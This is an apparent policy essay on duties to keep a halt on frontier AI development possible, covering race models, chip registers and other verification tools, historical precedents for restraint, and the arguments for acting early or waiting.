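No government, company or person can halt AI alone, so each could say that the duty belongs to the others. Southwood and Wiens point out that a duty to do one's part often depends on whether others do theirs. Mixing paint is pointless if the person who was going to paint the house has gone home. Doing one's part when others won't do theirs can even cause harm. A surgeon who starts an operation knowing that the colleague who should stitch up the patient has gone golfing may only make the patient's death more painful.

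Stopping AI development alone could resemble the surgeon's mistake if a less careful rival took the lead. But a government can do some things to keep a halt possible without anyone else's cooperation. If it registers the chips on its own territory, it will be better prepared for a later agreement even if its rival does nothing this year. The United States and China therefore each have duties they can meet separately, and their duties are the strongest because they have the most authority over chips and companies.

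One government's preparations may also change what the other does. Carlsmith gives an example in which the risk of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. The country does better to rush if its rival is rushing, but may do better to wait if its rival waits.

To see when waiting is better, suppose a country gives extinction a value of 0, a world it leads a value of 1, and a world its rival leads a value of v. Assume that if both wait, the outcome is halfway between the two kinds of leadership. Waiting together is worth 0.9 × (1 + v) ÷ 2, and rushing alone is worth 0.5. Waiting is better whenever v is above about 0.11, so even a country that strongly dislikes its rival's leadership could prefer to wait. In Gan's model, by contrast, without monitoring a country gains by advancing no matter what its rival does. If Carlsmith's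 picture is closer to the truth, a government that shows it is ready to cooperate makes its rival more likely to cooperate too. He cautions that a government that does not believe in the danger may rush regardless.

Companies decide whether to publish weights, so their main duty is to avoid destroying the option of a halt themselves. They cannot excuse publication by saying that governments should have banned it. Researchers have less power than companies but far more than voters, since relatively few people can advance frontier AI.

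Smaller countries mostly have influence rather than control. Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, argues in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Britain should lead a pause in developing the most advanced models. Britain could not enforce a global pause by itself, but it can propose terms and persuade others. Whether Britain has a duty to lead a pause is a separate question from whether it should help keep one possible.

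Citizens share the duty mainly through politics. According to Scher and colleagues, tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it is safe. Gilabert argues that painful choices are less troubling when the people who have to live with them help make them, which is a further reason to include the public rather than leave the option to halt to two governments and a few companies.

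Reluctance does not excuse any of these agents from the duty. In *Reply to Wiens* (2015), Estlund defends his view that justice may require action even from people who cannot bring themselves to act.

### How much the duty can demand

A duty to keep an option open could always require more work, since there will always be more chips to find. Dumitru (2022), in *Creating the Conditions for Intergenerational Justice*, argues that people who take dynamic duties seriously should direct their efforts to whatever would maximise the chance of a successful transition to a just society. Taken literally, this would be extremely demanding, but Dumitru's own proposal is to build social capital, the trust and networks that may make people more willing to share resources with future generations. Regular contact between American and Chinese officials would be a similar investment, and it costs little.

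Southwood and Wiens think nobody has a duty that would be unduly burdensome to fulfil, and that how much burden is undue depends partly on a person's options and resources. A government can pay for inspectors with a tiny part of its budget. A junior researcher who resigns in protest may lose a career and change nothing, so resigning may be admirable but not a duty.

Work on a halt also takes time from other ways of making AI safer. Carlsmith supports significant work on restraint but disagrees with advocates who want people working on AI safety to effectively abandon technical research in favor of restraint. He thinks learning how to make AI safe is worthwhile even for people who expect it to be difficult. The duty to keep a halt possible is therefore better understood as requiring part of society's effort.

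### Whether the duty lapses when success is unlikely

Some people think a halt is already so unlikely that nobody can have a duty to pursue one. Southwood and Wiens consider a harder case, in which a repressive state will stone a woman to death for adultery in twelve hours and nobody can save her. Many people would still feel bound to protest and lobby on her behalf, yet it seems that nobody can have a duty to achieve what they know is unattainable. Southwood and Wiens call duties not to give up in such cases "hopelessly utopian" duties, and ask how they could exist.

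A dynamic duty cannot explain the case, because nobody could change anything in time to make a rescue possible. Nor can people rationally try to save her if trying means intending to give themselves a chance they know they don't have. Southwood and Wiens propose instead that people can devote themselves to saving her. They act because saving her matters, and they do what would help if a rescue were feasible. Their protests honour her status as a person even though she will die.

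This kind of duty exists only when the effort is a way of honouring something. Southwood and Wiens give the campaign to end factory farming as a contrasting case, since its purpose is to reduce animal suffering. If ending factory farming were hopeless, campaigners could reduce suffering just as well by stopping the cruellest practices, so they would have no special duty to keep trying to end the whole industry.

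The main purpose of a halt is also to prevent harm. If a halt became hopeless, people could still serve that purpose by pursuing whatever reduced the danger, such as slower development or better defences. A campaigner could answer that developers wrong people by exposing them to a lethal risk without their consent, and that continued protest honours the people at risk. Even if this creates a duty to keep protesting, Southwood and Wiens allow that other considerations can outweigh it. They think people should give up on eradicating racial discrimination if that is the only way to reduce it effectively. Likewise, campaigners should not sacrifice an achievable agreement by holding out for a full halt that is hopeless.

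But a halt is not hopeless in their sense, which requires people to know they would certainly fail even if they kept trying. A 2% chance of success, as in Gilabert's card example, does not meet that requirement.

The strength of a dynamic duty depends less on the present chance of a successful halt than on how much people can change that chance. Suppose one government could raise the chance from 5% to 10%, while another could do nothing to change a 30% chance. The first government would have more reason to act.

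### Duties to people whom AI would help

More capable AI might cure people who are ill now, and a halt would make them wait. Carlsmith accepts that delay could seriously harm people alive today. Finke notes that most proposals to limit AI development plan to lift the limits eventually, because broad limits forgo benefits, but ending a halt would not help patients who died during it.

Keeping a halt possible does not by itself delay any medical treatment, and even a halt would leave existing models in use. The conflict with medical progress arises when precautions slow AI development, and it is greatest when the same model could speed up both medical research and the creation of dangerous AI.

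People's interests diverge once a precaution delays development. A patient with a year to live may reasonably prefer a new model that carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, because waiting means almost certain death. A healthy 20-year-old has much more to gain from waiting for a safer one. Governments have obligations to both, so a duty to prevent catastrophe does not automatically override the patient's claim. A register of chips harms neither of them, which is another reason the duty is clearest for precautions that don't slow development.

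## What governments could do now to keep the option

Governments could register chips and protect whistleblowers within a year, but some other precautions depend on equipment that nobody has finished designing. Barnett recommends that governments track existing chips, keep chip production in few places, develop ways to monitor what chips do, follow AI capabilities, and talk to rivals. He says the costs today are relatively small but gives no figures, and most other estimates give no figures either.

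The lead times below come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a November 2024 report by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI. They rated a method's feasibility "high" if they knew of no major technological hurdle, and "medium" if fewer than 200 experts could probably supply the missing technology in a year. The times cover both designing and introducing a method, and assume worldwide political will like America's after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates, which they made quickly.

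| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors who count chips in data centres | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors and cameras in chip factories | High | Under 1 year |
| Limits on data links between groups of chips | High | 1–2 years |
| Sensors for power use and network traffic | High | 1–2 years |
| Chips that report their own location | High | 2–4 years |
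| Chips that can run models but not train them | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Repeating samples of a data centre's work to check its records | Medium | 1–5 years |
| A data centre that rival states both trust | Medium | 1–6 years |
| A secure device beside each chip that monitors or restricts it | Medium | 2–5 years |

Preparing for inspections takes time, and the task grows the longer governments wait to start, because inspectors have to cover smaller and smaller clusters as training methods improve.

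### Tracking chips

A register of AI chips would slow their spread to places governments do not know about. Owners would tell a regulator which chips they have and where, and sellers would update the entry after each sale. Inspectors would count a random sample in each data centre and install cameras to show whether chips move between visits. Nuclear treaties already include this kind of shared monitoring, but Scher and Thiergart knew of no central register of AI chips.

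The MIRI draft treaty would give governments 120 days to find their large clusters. Building a register of chips could take up to a year even with strong political will, so a government that waited for the treaty might well miss the deadline. The direct burden is mostly officials' time and owners' paperwork. Admitting foreign inspectors is politically difficult, but a government can register the chips on its own territory without them.

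A chip could also report its own location. Servers in known places would send it a signal and time the reply, which would show the farthest the chip could be from each server. Scher and Thiergart expect developing this feature to take two to four years, partly because the chip must protect a secret key that identifies it. By that estimate, work that began in 2027 would finish between 2029 and 2031. Barnett wants governments to require the feature in the next generation of chips, and wants chips that cannot prove their location to stop working.

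Tracking chips is also easier when fewer people own them. Barnett suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power remotely instead. Scher and Thiergart suggest a gentler method: offering universities and small companies tax breaks or support if they move their chips into large data centres.

### Keeping chip production in few places

Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so governments can count new chips before they spread. Inspectors, cameras and stock audits could be in place within a year. But chipmaking could move to countries that would refuse inspections, so Barnett wants governments to allow exports of chipmaking machines only to countries likely to accept verification later.

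Under such export controls, the machine makers lose customers and the excluded country has more reason to build its own industry. Scher and Thiergart accept that this could happen in China, though they do not know how large the effect would be. Controls also need the cooperation of every country that makes an essential machine or component, and a government can abandon them later.

The hardwired pause goes further by relying on chips that can run models but cannot practically train them. Scher and Thiergart expected such chips to take at least two years to develop and test, with mass production to follow. They also warned that it might be effectively impossible to make the restriction hold against a determined state and against better training methods in future. A ten-year pause would therefore depend on a restriction that may fail. Governments could fund the research now to find out whether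 it works before they have to rely on it.

### Telling training from use

A halt that lets people keep existing models needs inspectors who can tell ordinary use from training. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call layers:

- security features inside AI chips, which can help keep a protected log of what each chip did
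- devices that copy the data passing between chips, for confidential analysis
- sensors that measure physical signs such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each layer could verify compliance by itself once fully developed, so a weakness in one would not ruin the whole system. Baker and colleagues drew on 18 expert interviews for the paper, which had not been peer reviewed. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so the layers would not verify compliance in the small clusters that a long halt would also have to cover.

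Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence need little preparation, but nobody knows how many violations they would catch. The chip features, copying devices and sensors need more research, pilot projects and deliberate attempts to break them before a state could rely on them against a determined rival.

One of the simplest methods needs no access to a company's code. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a small group can answer text questions on its own. Inspectors could require data centres to arrange their chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. They would confirm the wiring with cameras and visits. Existing technology is nearly enough for this, but the slow links might hamper permitted models that handle images or video, and advances in distributed training might make the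 method less effective.

Another approach is to check a data centre's records by repeating some of its work. The owner records what the chips did, and a second data centre that both governments trust runs a sample again. If the results match, the record is probably accurate. Chips do not always produce exactly the same numbers when they repeat a calculation, which until recently was a small technical obstacle. MIRI reports that a 2026 paper by Naci Cankaya solved this for the use of trained models. Once auditors know the details of a developer's setup, they can reproduce its outputs exactly, even on different hardware.

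Cankaya and others also proposed a device that would sit on every cable into or out of a data centre and keep a scrambled fingerprint of the traffic. Auditors could not read the data, but they could ask the owner to resend some of it and check whether the fingerprints match. This device and the training detector from the same workshop are progress since Scher and Thiergart made their ratings. A data centre that rivals trust would still take the longest of the items on the list, because its builders would have to convince both governments that no supplier had hidden a weakness in the hardware.

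Inspectors can often make up for missing technology with more access. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors who read developers' code could be ready in one to two years. But that code is among the most sensitive information a government may have, so they suggest the inspectors might have to live on site for a time with limited contact with home. Better equipment would let rivals check each other while learning less about each other's secrets, which would make a halt easier to agree to and enforce.

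### Checking research

Monitoring large data centres would not stop researchers from finding better training methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers needed fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity for about half of these innovations, below the 16 that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. Restrictions on research therefore depend heavily on people, and Scher estimates that tens of thousands have the relevant skills.

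He lists 28 possible methods, many with precedents in other fields:

- The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, more than $2 billion in total since 2010. An AI agreement could add asylum for whistleblowers and their families.
- Since 1978, American nuclear power plants have had full-time resident inspectors. Auditors could work inside AI companies in the same way.
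- The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff, and lets members demand an inspection of any site at short notice. No member has yet used the right to demand one.

Governments could introduce whistleblower channels, interviews and signed statements of compliance without new technology. AI systems that read a company's code and report only suspected violations would intrude less than human auditors, but inspectors would need to know that the systems work well and have access to everything they should check.

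Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut total effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls this estimate speculative, and the reduction would depend on whether people believe they would be punished. The estimate also assumes that people do most of the work, since a project run by AI systems would have few experts to interview. He is unsure how easy these restrictions would be to verify.

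Before any halt, governments only need to prepare for one. They could pay for automated code review and open secure channels for whistleblowers without restricting any research.

### Reporting, staff and legal powers

A government also needs to know when AI is becoming dangerous and to have the people and laws to respond. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes ways to prepare for this without regulating development itself. It recommends public documents that outsiders can examine and confidential reports to the government that can include trade secrets. Independent auditors would later check that companies follow their own safety plans.

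Capability reporting could place very little burden on companies. According to Winter and Bullock, a U.S. rule proposed under President Biden would have required roughly five companies to email the government every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea, but the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it. Barnett would also require companies to report incidents and the chips they hold, which would link capability reporting to the chip register.

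Reports depend on the tests behind them, and Scher and Thiergart describe the science of testing models as still in its early stages, so a government could receive every report on time and still miss a dangerous ability. Whistleblowers provide a second source of information. Winter and Bullock want a federal law that protects employees who report a serious danger even when no law has been broken, because a company can create a dangerous model legally.

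Governments may take longer to hire experts than to pass laws. Companies can pay many times a government salary, and Winter and Bullock say that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years. They suggest a reserve of private-sector specialists whom the government could call on in an emergency. Britain's AI Security Institute has roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Winter and Bullock consider even that far too little.

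Rules written too early can also go out of date. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind its highly capable R1 model. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, or pass rules that take effect only if a specified danger appears. A compute threshold in a treaty needs the same flexibility.

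Governments could also help companies protect their models' weights, since a halt is much harder once a dangerous model has been stolen. Winter and Bullock propose detailed security standards that companies would have to meet to win federal contracts. Scher and Thiergart think protecting weights against the most capable states could take many years, so this is one of the measures to start earliest.

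### Talking to rivals

Neither the US nor the Chinese government can prepare a trusted verification system alone. Barnett suggests that they begin by exchanging the locations of major AI data centres and details of what their AI systems can do. This would give officials practice working together and help each government judge when to halt AI development. The exchanges would cost little, but each government would reveal something about its strengths and might learn little if the other withheld information. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres in sensitive military sites, where foreign inspectors would be least welcome.

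Verification may also have commercial benefits. Baker and colleagues argue that if the United States could check how buyers use exported chips, it could replace some country-wide bans with narrower rules, and American companies could sell more. This would give China a reason to accept some monitoring before anyone agreed to a halt.

Diplomacy can also speed up after a shock. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, which led to deep and fairly quick cooperation.

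### The off switch and radical optionality

Winter and Bullock agree with MIRI that institutions take years to build and that a government which waits for certainty will start too late. Both programmes call for better information about AI companies and better security for model weights. Winter and Bullock say people who want a treaty should support their measures in the meantime, because these are politically realistic.

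The off switch and radical optionality differ in what governments should be able to do. In its summary of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI describes the off switch as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for shutting down dangerous AI projects and verifying that none exists anywhere in the world. Radical optionality aims to prepare democratic governments for many possible futures, including ones that need no strict rules. *Radical Optionality* (2026), LawAI's announcement of an essay by its director and a senior research fellow, says governments should avoid overregulating in the short term while rapidly building institutions, information channels and legal authorities.

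Winter and Bullock reject a treaty banning frontier development because they consider it bad policy and see no realistic chance of one soon. They think new technologies usually benefit society in the long run. They also doubt that restricting democracies would make the world safer, since authoritarian states would almost certainly continue. MIRI shares this worry about unilateral restraint, so the halt it proposes depends on verification. The two sides disagree about whether a verified halt is achievable and whether its benefits would justify the lost innovation.

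The programmes differ widely in what they would leave governments able to do. Radical optionality alone would not give governments the option to halt, because an American agency might know exactly what five American companies were training but still be unable to check a laboratory in China.

Winter and Bullock's reasoning could support more measures than they propose. They would spend almost unlimited public money on measures that do not slow innovation, and argue that a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost even if the money were otherwise wasted. Their list omits paying engineers to test sensors, which would not slow innovation, and registering large clusters, which would barely slow it. Moving small owners' chips into shared data centres would be harder to reconcile with their approach, because it restricts how people can experiment.

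### Objections to building the tools

Governments with more power to regulate may use it unwisely. Winter and Bullock warn that regulators given new powers may see a need for them everywhere. They respond that elected politicians should oversee the agencies, and that most of their proposed measures provide information and staff without giving officials new powers to issue orders. They deliberately left out broader emergency powers. They cite the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic as a warning, because they think officials abused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a domestic company.

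The objection is stronger against MIRI's programme because it needs stronger powers. MIRI replies that the risk of permanent authoritarian control is relatively low if countries build the off switch together, and higher if one country has already gained a decisive lead. This is a better answer to the danger of one state dominating others than to the danger of a state using its chip register against its own citizens. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting verification to very large projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would protect citizens more directly.

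Checking research involves watching people, most of whom will have done nothing wrong. Scher's list includes monitoring software on work devices, restricted workplaces and lie detectors, though scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable for screening. He warns that governments could misuse some of these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Whistleblower channels carry little of this risk, so a government could adopt them now and introduce workplace surveillance only during a halt that had public support.

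Smaller states could lose more than they gain. Scher and Thiergart want chips in fewer countries, and they consider refusing exports by default to countries that are not close American allies, though they acknowledge that this could have significant negative effects. Barnett's alternative is remote access, which would let a university in Jakarta use powerful chips without owning any. But the country that hosts the chips can withdraw access, as the United States showed in November 2026 when it restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. A fair system would need to guarantee access to states that gave up the chance to own large clusters.

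Governments could also use monitoring equipment for purposes other than the ones that justified it. A secure device beside each chip could enforce many rules, which an international authority could change remotely. Scher and Thiergart consider this flexibility a major advantage, because governments would not have to decide the rules in advance. But the same device could enforce a trade embargo or shut down a political opponent's data centre. Its design would therefore have to limit its use, since one government's promise would not reassure the chips' owners. Simpler measures, such as counting chips or limiting their data links, do fewer things and are harder to misuse.

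### What governments had adopted by late 2026

Governments have adopted more measures to learn about AI companies than to check on each other. California and New York require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and the European Union's code of practice also calls for detailed reports on individual models. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models; Law Takes Effect January 1, 2027*, April 2026).

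Whistleblower protection was patchy. California's law on catastrophic risks covers only employees whose work involves managing those risks. From August 2026, EU protection was due to cover people who report violations of the AI Act, but generally not those who report dangers that break no EU law. A bipartisan bill in Congress would protect American employees who report substantial dangers, but it had not passed when Winter and Bullock wrote in April.

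| Measure | In place by late 2026 | Still missing for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | American export licences for some chips and destinations | A full register and inspections |
| Concentrated production | Few factories, and limits on sales of chipmaking machines to China | Inspectors in the factories |
| Monitoring chip use | Research prototypes | Equipment that rival governments trust |
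| Reporting | State and EU rules, and voluntary federal testing before release | Compulsory reports of training runs to the American government |
| Institutions | Public testing bodies in Britain and the United States, and the European AI Office | Trained international inspectors |
| Diplomacy | An American–Chinese dialogue and a planned channel for incidents | Any agreement on verification |

The White House accord adds outside auditors, but the companies hire them. Some of the gaps in the table will take years to close because the technology is unfinished, but each government could build the missing chip register on its own territory with the technology it already has.

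## Claims that a halt is impossible, and when to act

People often dismiss the idea of a halt before anyone has considered how to prepare for one. The philosopher Juha Räikkä, whom Lawford-Smith quotes, wrote in 1998 that people have always had some tendency to reject new proposals as impossible or utopian. Lawford-Smith points out that people could once have asked whether abolishing slavery or winning equal rights for women was feasible, and we now know that both were. But sceptics are sometimes right. Dozens of governments signed a pact renouncing war in 1928, and the Second World War began eleven years later.

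AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* describes the same habit among people who worry about AI. Some think they might build a machine that could remake the world, yet regard coordinating many people to stop it as delusional. The usual answer to whether anyone should try to slow AI research is "of course not", and the subject is dropped. The essay takes no strong view on what should be done, but tentatively suggests that people should probably try something.

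### How expecting a race can cause one

A government that expects its rival to race may decide to race too, even if it would have waited had it expected the rival to wait. Carlsmith compares this to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters catch a stag if they cooperate, but each will settle for a hare if he expects the others to leave.

His example of two countries, with extinction risks of 50% if the country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does and 10% if both wait, shows how much expectations can matter. As before, let extinction be worth 0 and a world the country leads be worth 1, and suppose a world its rival leads is worth 0.5. Assume also that if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The country's expected payoffs are then:

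| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Country waits** | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| **Country rushes** | 0.50 | 0.35 |

If the government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival will wait, waiting is worth 0.4375 and rushing 0.425, so it waits. Below about 46%, rushing is worth more. Suppose its advisers persuade it that cooperation is hopeless, and it lowers its estimate to 40%. Waiting is now worth 0.39 and rushing 0.41, so it rushes. Its rival sees this and rushes too, and the advisers seem to have been right.

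The less a government values a world led by its rival, the surer it needs to be that the rival will wait to justify waiting itself. If it values that world at only 0.2, it should wait only if it is at least 84% sure that the rival will too. A government that waits because it wrongly expects its rival to wait gets 0.20 instead of the 0.35 it would get by rushing too.

Expectations have this effect only in some situations. Gan's agreement game has both a cooperative and a racing equilibrium when monitoring is good enough. Without monitoring, it is a prisoner's dilemma, and expectations make no difference. They also do not matter to a government that does not believe in the danger and would race regardless. In either case, a forecast of a race would be correct even if nobody believed it.

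Pessimism can also prevent a halt by discouraging preparation. If officials think verification will never work, they won't pay engineers to develop it, and a later government will have no working equipment.

### Telling a forecast from a self-fulfilling claim

One way to test a claim that a halt is impossible is to ask whether the obstacle would remain if both governments believed that a halt could work and that the other would keep to it. If it would, the claim does not depend on pessimism. If it would not, the claim may be accurate, but mainly because people believe it.

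| Claim | If both governments expected a halt to hold |
|---|---|
| Nobody can recall published weights | The copies would still exist |
| Better training methods will defeat a fixed threshold | They still would, though perhaps later |
| The United States and China will race | Each would lose a main reason to race |
| Governments cannot verify a halt | They would have reason to build the tools, but it would take years |
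| The American president opposes controls | He might still object, because he also values AI's benefits |

Past behaviour is weaker evidence for claims about rivalry than it seems. If two countries have raced for ten years, that is a good reason to predict an eleventh, but each may have raced because it expected the other to. Evidence of how they behave when each expects the other to cooperate would be more informative, and there is very little of it for AI.

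A useful forecast should also specify who will fail to do what, by when, and what evidence would change the forecaster's mind. City Journal's *Should We Pause AI* argues that AI progress won't stop globally because no existing system of global governance could get all the world's governments to agree. That is a fair description of the present, but it doesn't show whether governments could create such a system. A halt also wouldn't need every government to join willingly. Carlsmith describes a range of arrangements, from fully voluntary ones to restraint that one country imposes on the rest, and thinks a realistic one might mix rewards with pressure.

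Other people are more hopeful. A researcher whom Reed interviewed thinks that fewer than ten company heads and political leaders might be able to slow frontier development substantially. The summary of *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports that Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, believes the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence. The same test applies to these opinions. Ten people may be enough to slow development for a while, but a lasting halt would need their successors' cooperation, as well as inspectors and laws.

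A forecast can also help prevent what it predicts. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975 unless efforts to stop testing succeeded. Governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty over the next five years, and today there are nine nuclear powers. Unlike a claim of impossibility, Kennedy's warning included a way to avoid the outcome.

### The record of technological restraint

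People have delayed or abandoned many technologies that someone wanted to build. States have considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and given up most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton nuclear bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. The United States also abandoned its plans for nuclear-powered aircraft because of their cost and danger.

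The reasons for restraint matter more than the number of cases. Some technologies were abandoned because they were expensive, unnecessary or unlikely to work, so they are weak evidence about whether governments could give up a profitable one. Political infighting stopped others, including an early version of a national computer network in the Soviet Union. In England, investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Only a few cases seem to have involved concern about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure, and those are the closest precedents for a halt.

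The historical record probably leaves out many cases of restraint. The weapons that states built are well known, while the plans that officials rejected appear only in footnotes or remain classified. Historians may also miss restraint by assuming that a government stopped because the technology could not work, when it was actually worried about the danger.

But secrecy hides violations too. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, which had no effective means of verification. Carlsmith sees a parallel with AI research, where a state could keep a secret team working on better training methods. Unknown cases are therefore not clearly grounds for optimism. Nobody has a complete list of the technologies that people seriously tried to stop either, so nobody can calculate how often such attempts succeed.

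AI also lacks several features that made earlier restraint easier. Many abandoned projects had one owner, a long and uncertain path to any result, and no profitable product along the way. By contrast, several companies are developing frontier AI, and they can sell each new model. The public dislikes nuclear and biological weapons much more than it dislikes chatbots. The record of past restraint is good evidence that people don't always build whatever they can, but it does not show that a halt on AI would be easy or wise.

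### START and the Montreal Protocol

The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) shows that rivals can accept inspections they have long refused. The Soviet Union kept foreign inspectors out of its military sites for decades, then changed its position in the late 1980s under Mikhail Gorbachev. The treaty let the Soviet Union and the United States inspect each other's bases, and limited each to 6,000 warheads, under its counting rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Someone who declared such inspections impossible in 1982 would have had good evidence from past Soviet behaviour, but would have been wrong within ten years.

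Missiles are easier to verify than training methods, however. Inspectors can count missiles, and a few hidden warheads would have mattered little when each side kept thousands, but a hidden AI project could matter a great deal if it produced a single dangerous model. Missiles also have no commercial market, so the treaty did not require either government to restrain a profitable industry. Good relations did not last, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the successor treaty.

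The Montreal Protocol restrained an industry. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the protocol two years later, before researchers had firmly established what caused the hole. The protocol has since eliminated about 99% of the chemicals it controls, and every member of the United Nations has joined.

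Several parts of the protocol could be useful in an AI agreement. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. Developing countries got extra time and, from 1990, money to comply. Governments tightened the limits repeatedly as the science improved, and an AI agreement would similarly have to lower its compute threshold.

But manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals and keep selling refrigerators, while a company that sells ever more capable AI has no obvious substitute product. Cheating was also easier to detect, because gases released anywhere mix into air that anyone can sample. Scientists noticed rising emissions of one banned CFC and traced much of the increase to eastern China, but nothing similar reveals a secret training run. Finally, the ozone layer can recover over several decades if people stop damaging it, but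 nobody can undo the release of a dangerous model's weights.

### Reasons to act early

The main argument for acting early is Barnett's point that the loss of the option may give no warning.

Institutions also take a long time to build. The START negotiations began in 1982 and took nine years to produce a treaty, which took more than three further years to enter into force. Governments can move much faster when they are frightened. In the Second World War, the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money, an example Carlsmith takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. But money would not immediately produce chip sensors that rivals trust.

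Waiting for a clear warning assumes that there will be one. The Ord summary notes that with cars, guns and other technologies, people met weaker versions first and learned from manageable harms. If five years of AI advances arrived in one, society could skip the failures that would otherwise prompt regulation. The incidents of 2026 were warnings of this kind, but nobody can be sure that the next stage will also produce small accidents first.

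### Reasons to wait

Some arguments for waiting are arguments against halting AI development, and apply only weakly to preparing for a halt. The most developed one concerns the benefits lost by halting. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and aligned superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

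In Bostrom's simplest model, people now alive have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching increases their life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, that is, if x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%. Both limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom lets safety improve over time, a delay is often worthwhile, but usually for less than ten years. He counts only the interests of people alive today, not the loss of all future generations.

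Carlsmith thinks Bostrom overstates the harm of delay. Bostrom's figure implies that a person has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, whereas Carlsmith uses 0.75%, based on about 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1% a year. On his simple version of the problem, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by more than the other risks people face that year.

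Suppose the risk from AI is 20% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of delay cuts the risk by two percentage points, which is less than Bostrom's 2.5% death rate, so by his figure a delay would hardly be worth starting. With Carlsmith's 0.75%, it would be worth continuing for about nine years, and with the 0.1% figure, which concerns the survival of civilisation, for about 28. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that how long a halt should last depends heavily on whose interests count.

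Bostrom prefers to move quickly towards very capable AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Such a late pause would be hard to enforce internationally, because a model that can automate AI research might already exist by then. People who want a halt only at the last moment therefore have a strong reason to prepare enforcement early.

Other reasons for waiting include:

- **Backlash.** A badly designed restriction could turn the public against AI safety and make a later halt harder to achieve.
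- **Ground ceded to rivals.** If democracies slow down first, authoritarian governments could catch up and use AI to gain lasting power. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* includes the similar objection that a halt by one country or company would favour the least responsible developers.
- **Sudden catch-up.** Chips and methods may keep improving during a pause, so developers could make a large jump when it ends. The same discussion suggests that progress might instead return only gradually and partially to its earlier trend.
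- **Better knowledge.** Governments will know more in five years about which models are dangerous and which kinds of monitoring work, so they could avoid spending money on the wrong equipment.

The objections about lost benefits and sudden catch-up do not apply to a chip register, because it slows nobody down. The risk of backlash and the prospect of knowing more later are stronger objections to preparing early, because an unpopular or badly designed register could make the next one harder to introduce. A halt itself may also sacrifice fewer benefits than it appears to. Reed's interviewee notes that people could spend years learning to use existing models more fully, so a halt need not stop economic growth. City Journal cites the same unused potential to argue that a pause would not avoid the disruption AI will cause.

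### Carlsmith's case for brakes

Carlsmith supports building the ability to restrain AI now but doubts that a long international halt would work. He thinks a wise and well-coordinated world would probably slow the development of superintelligence for several years, because early safety research should reduce the risk quickly. He does not think that justifies any halt in the real world, where restraint may be ineffective, badly run or hard to end.

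He is relatively optimistic about domestic rules. A regulator could require companies to prove that a model is safe before building the next one, much as regulators already do for aircraft and nuclear power. The companies could keep competing, and the regulator would not need to build or control any AI itself.

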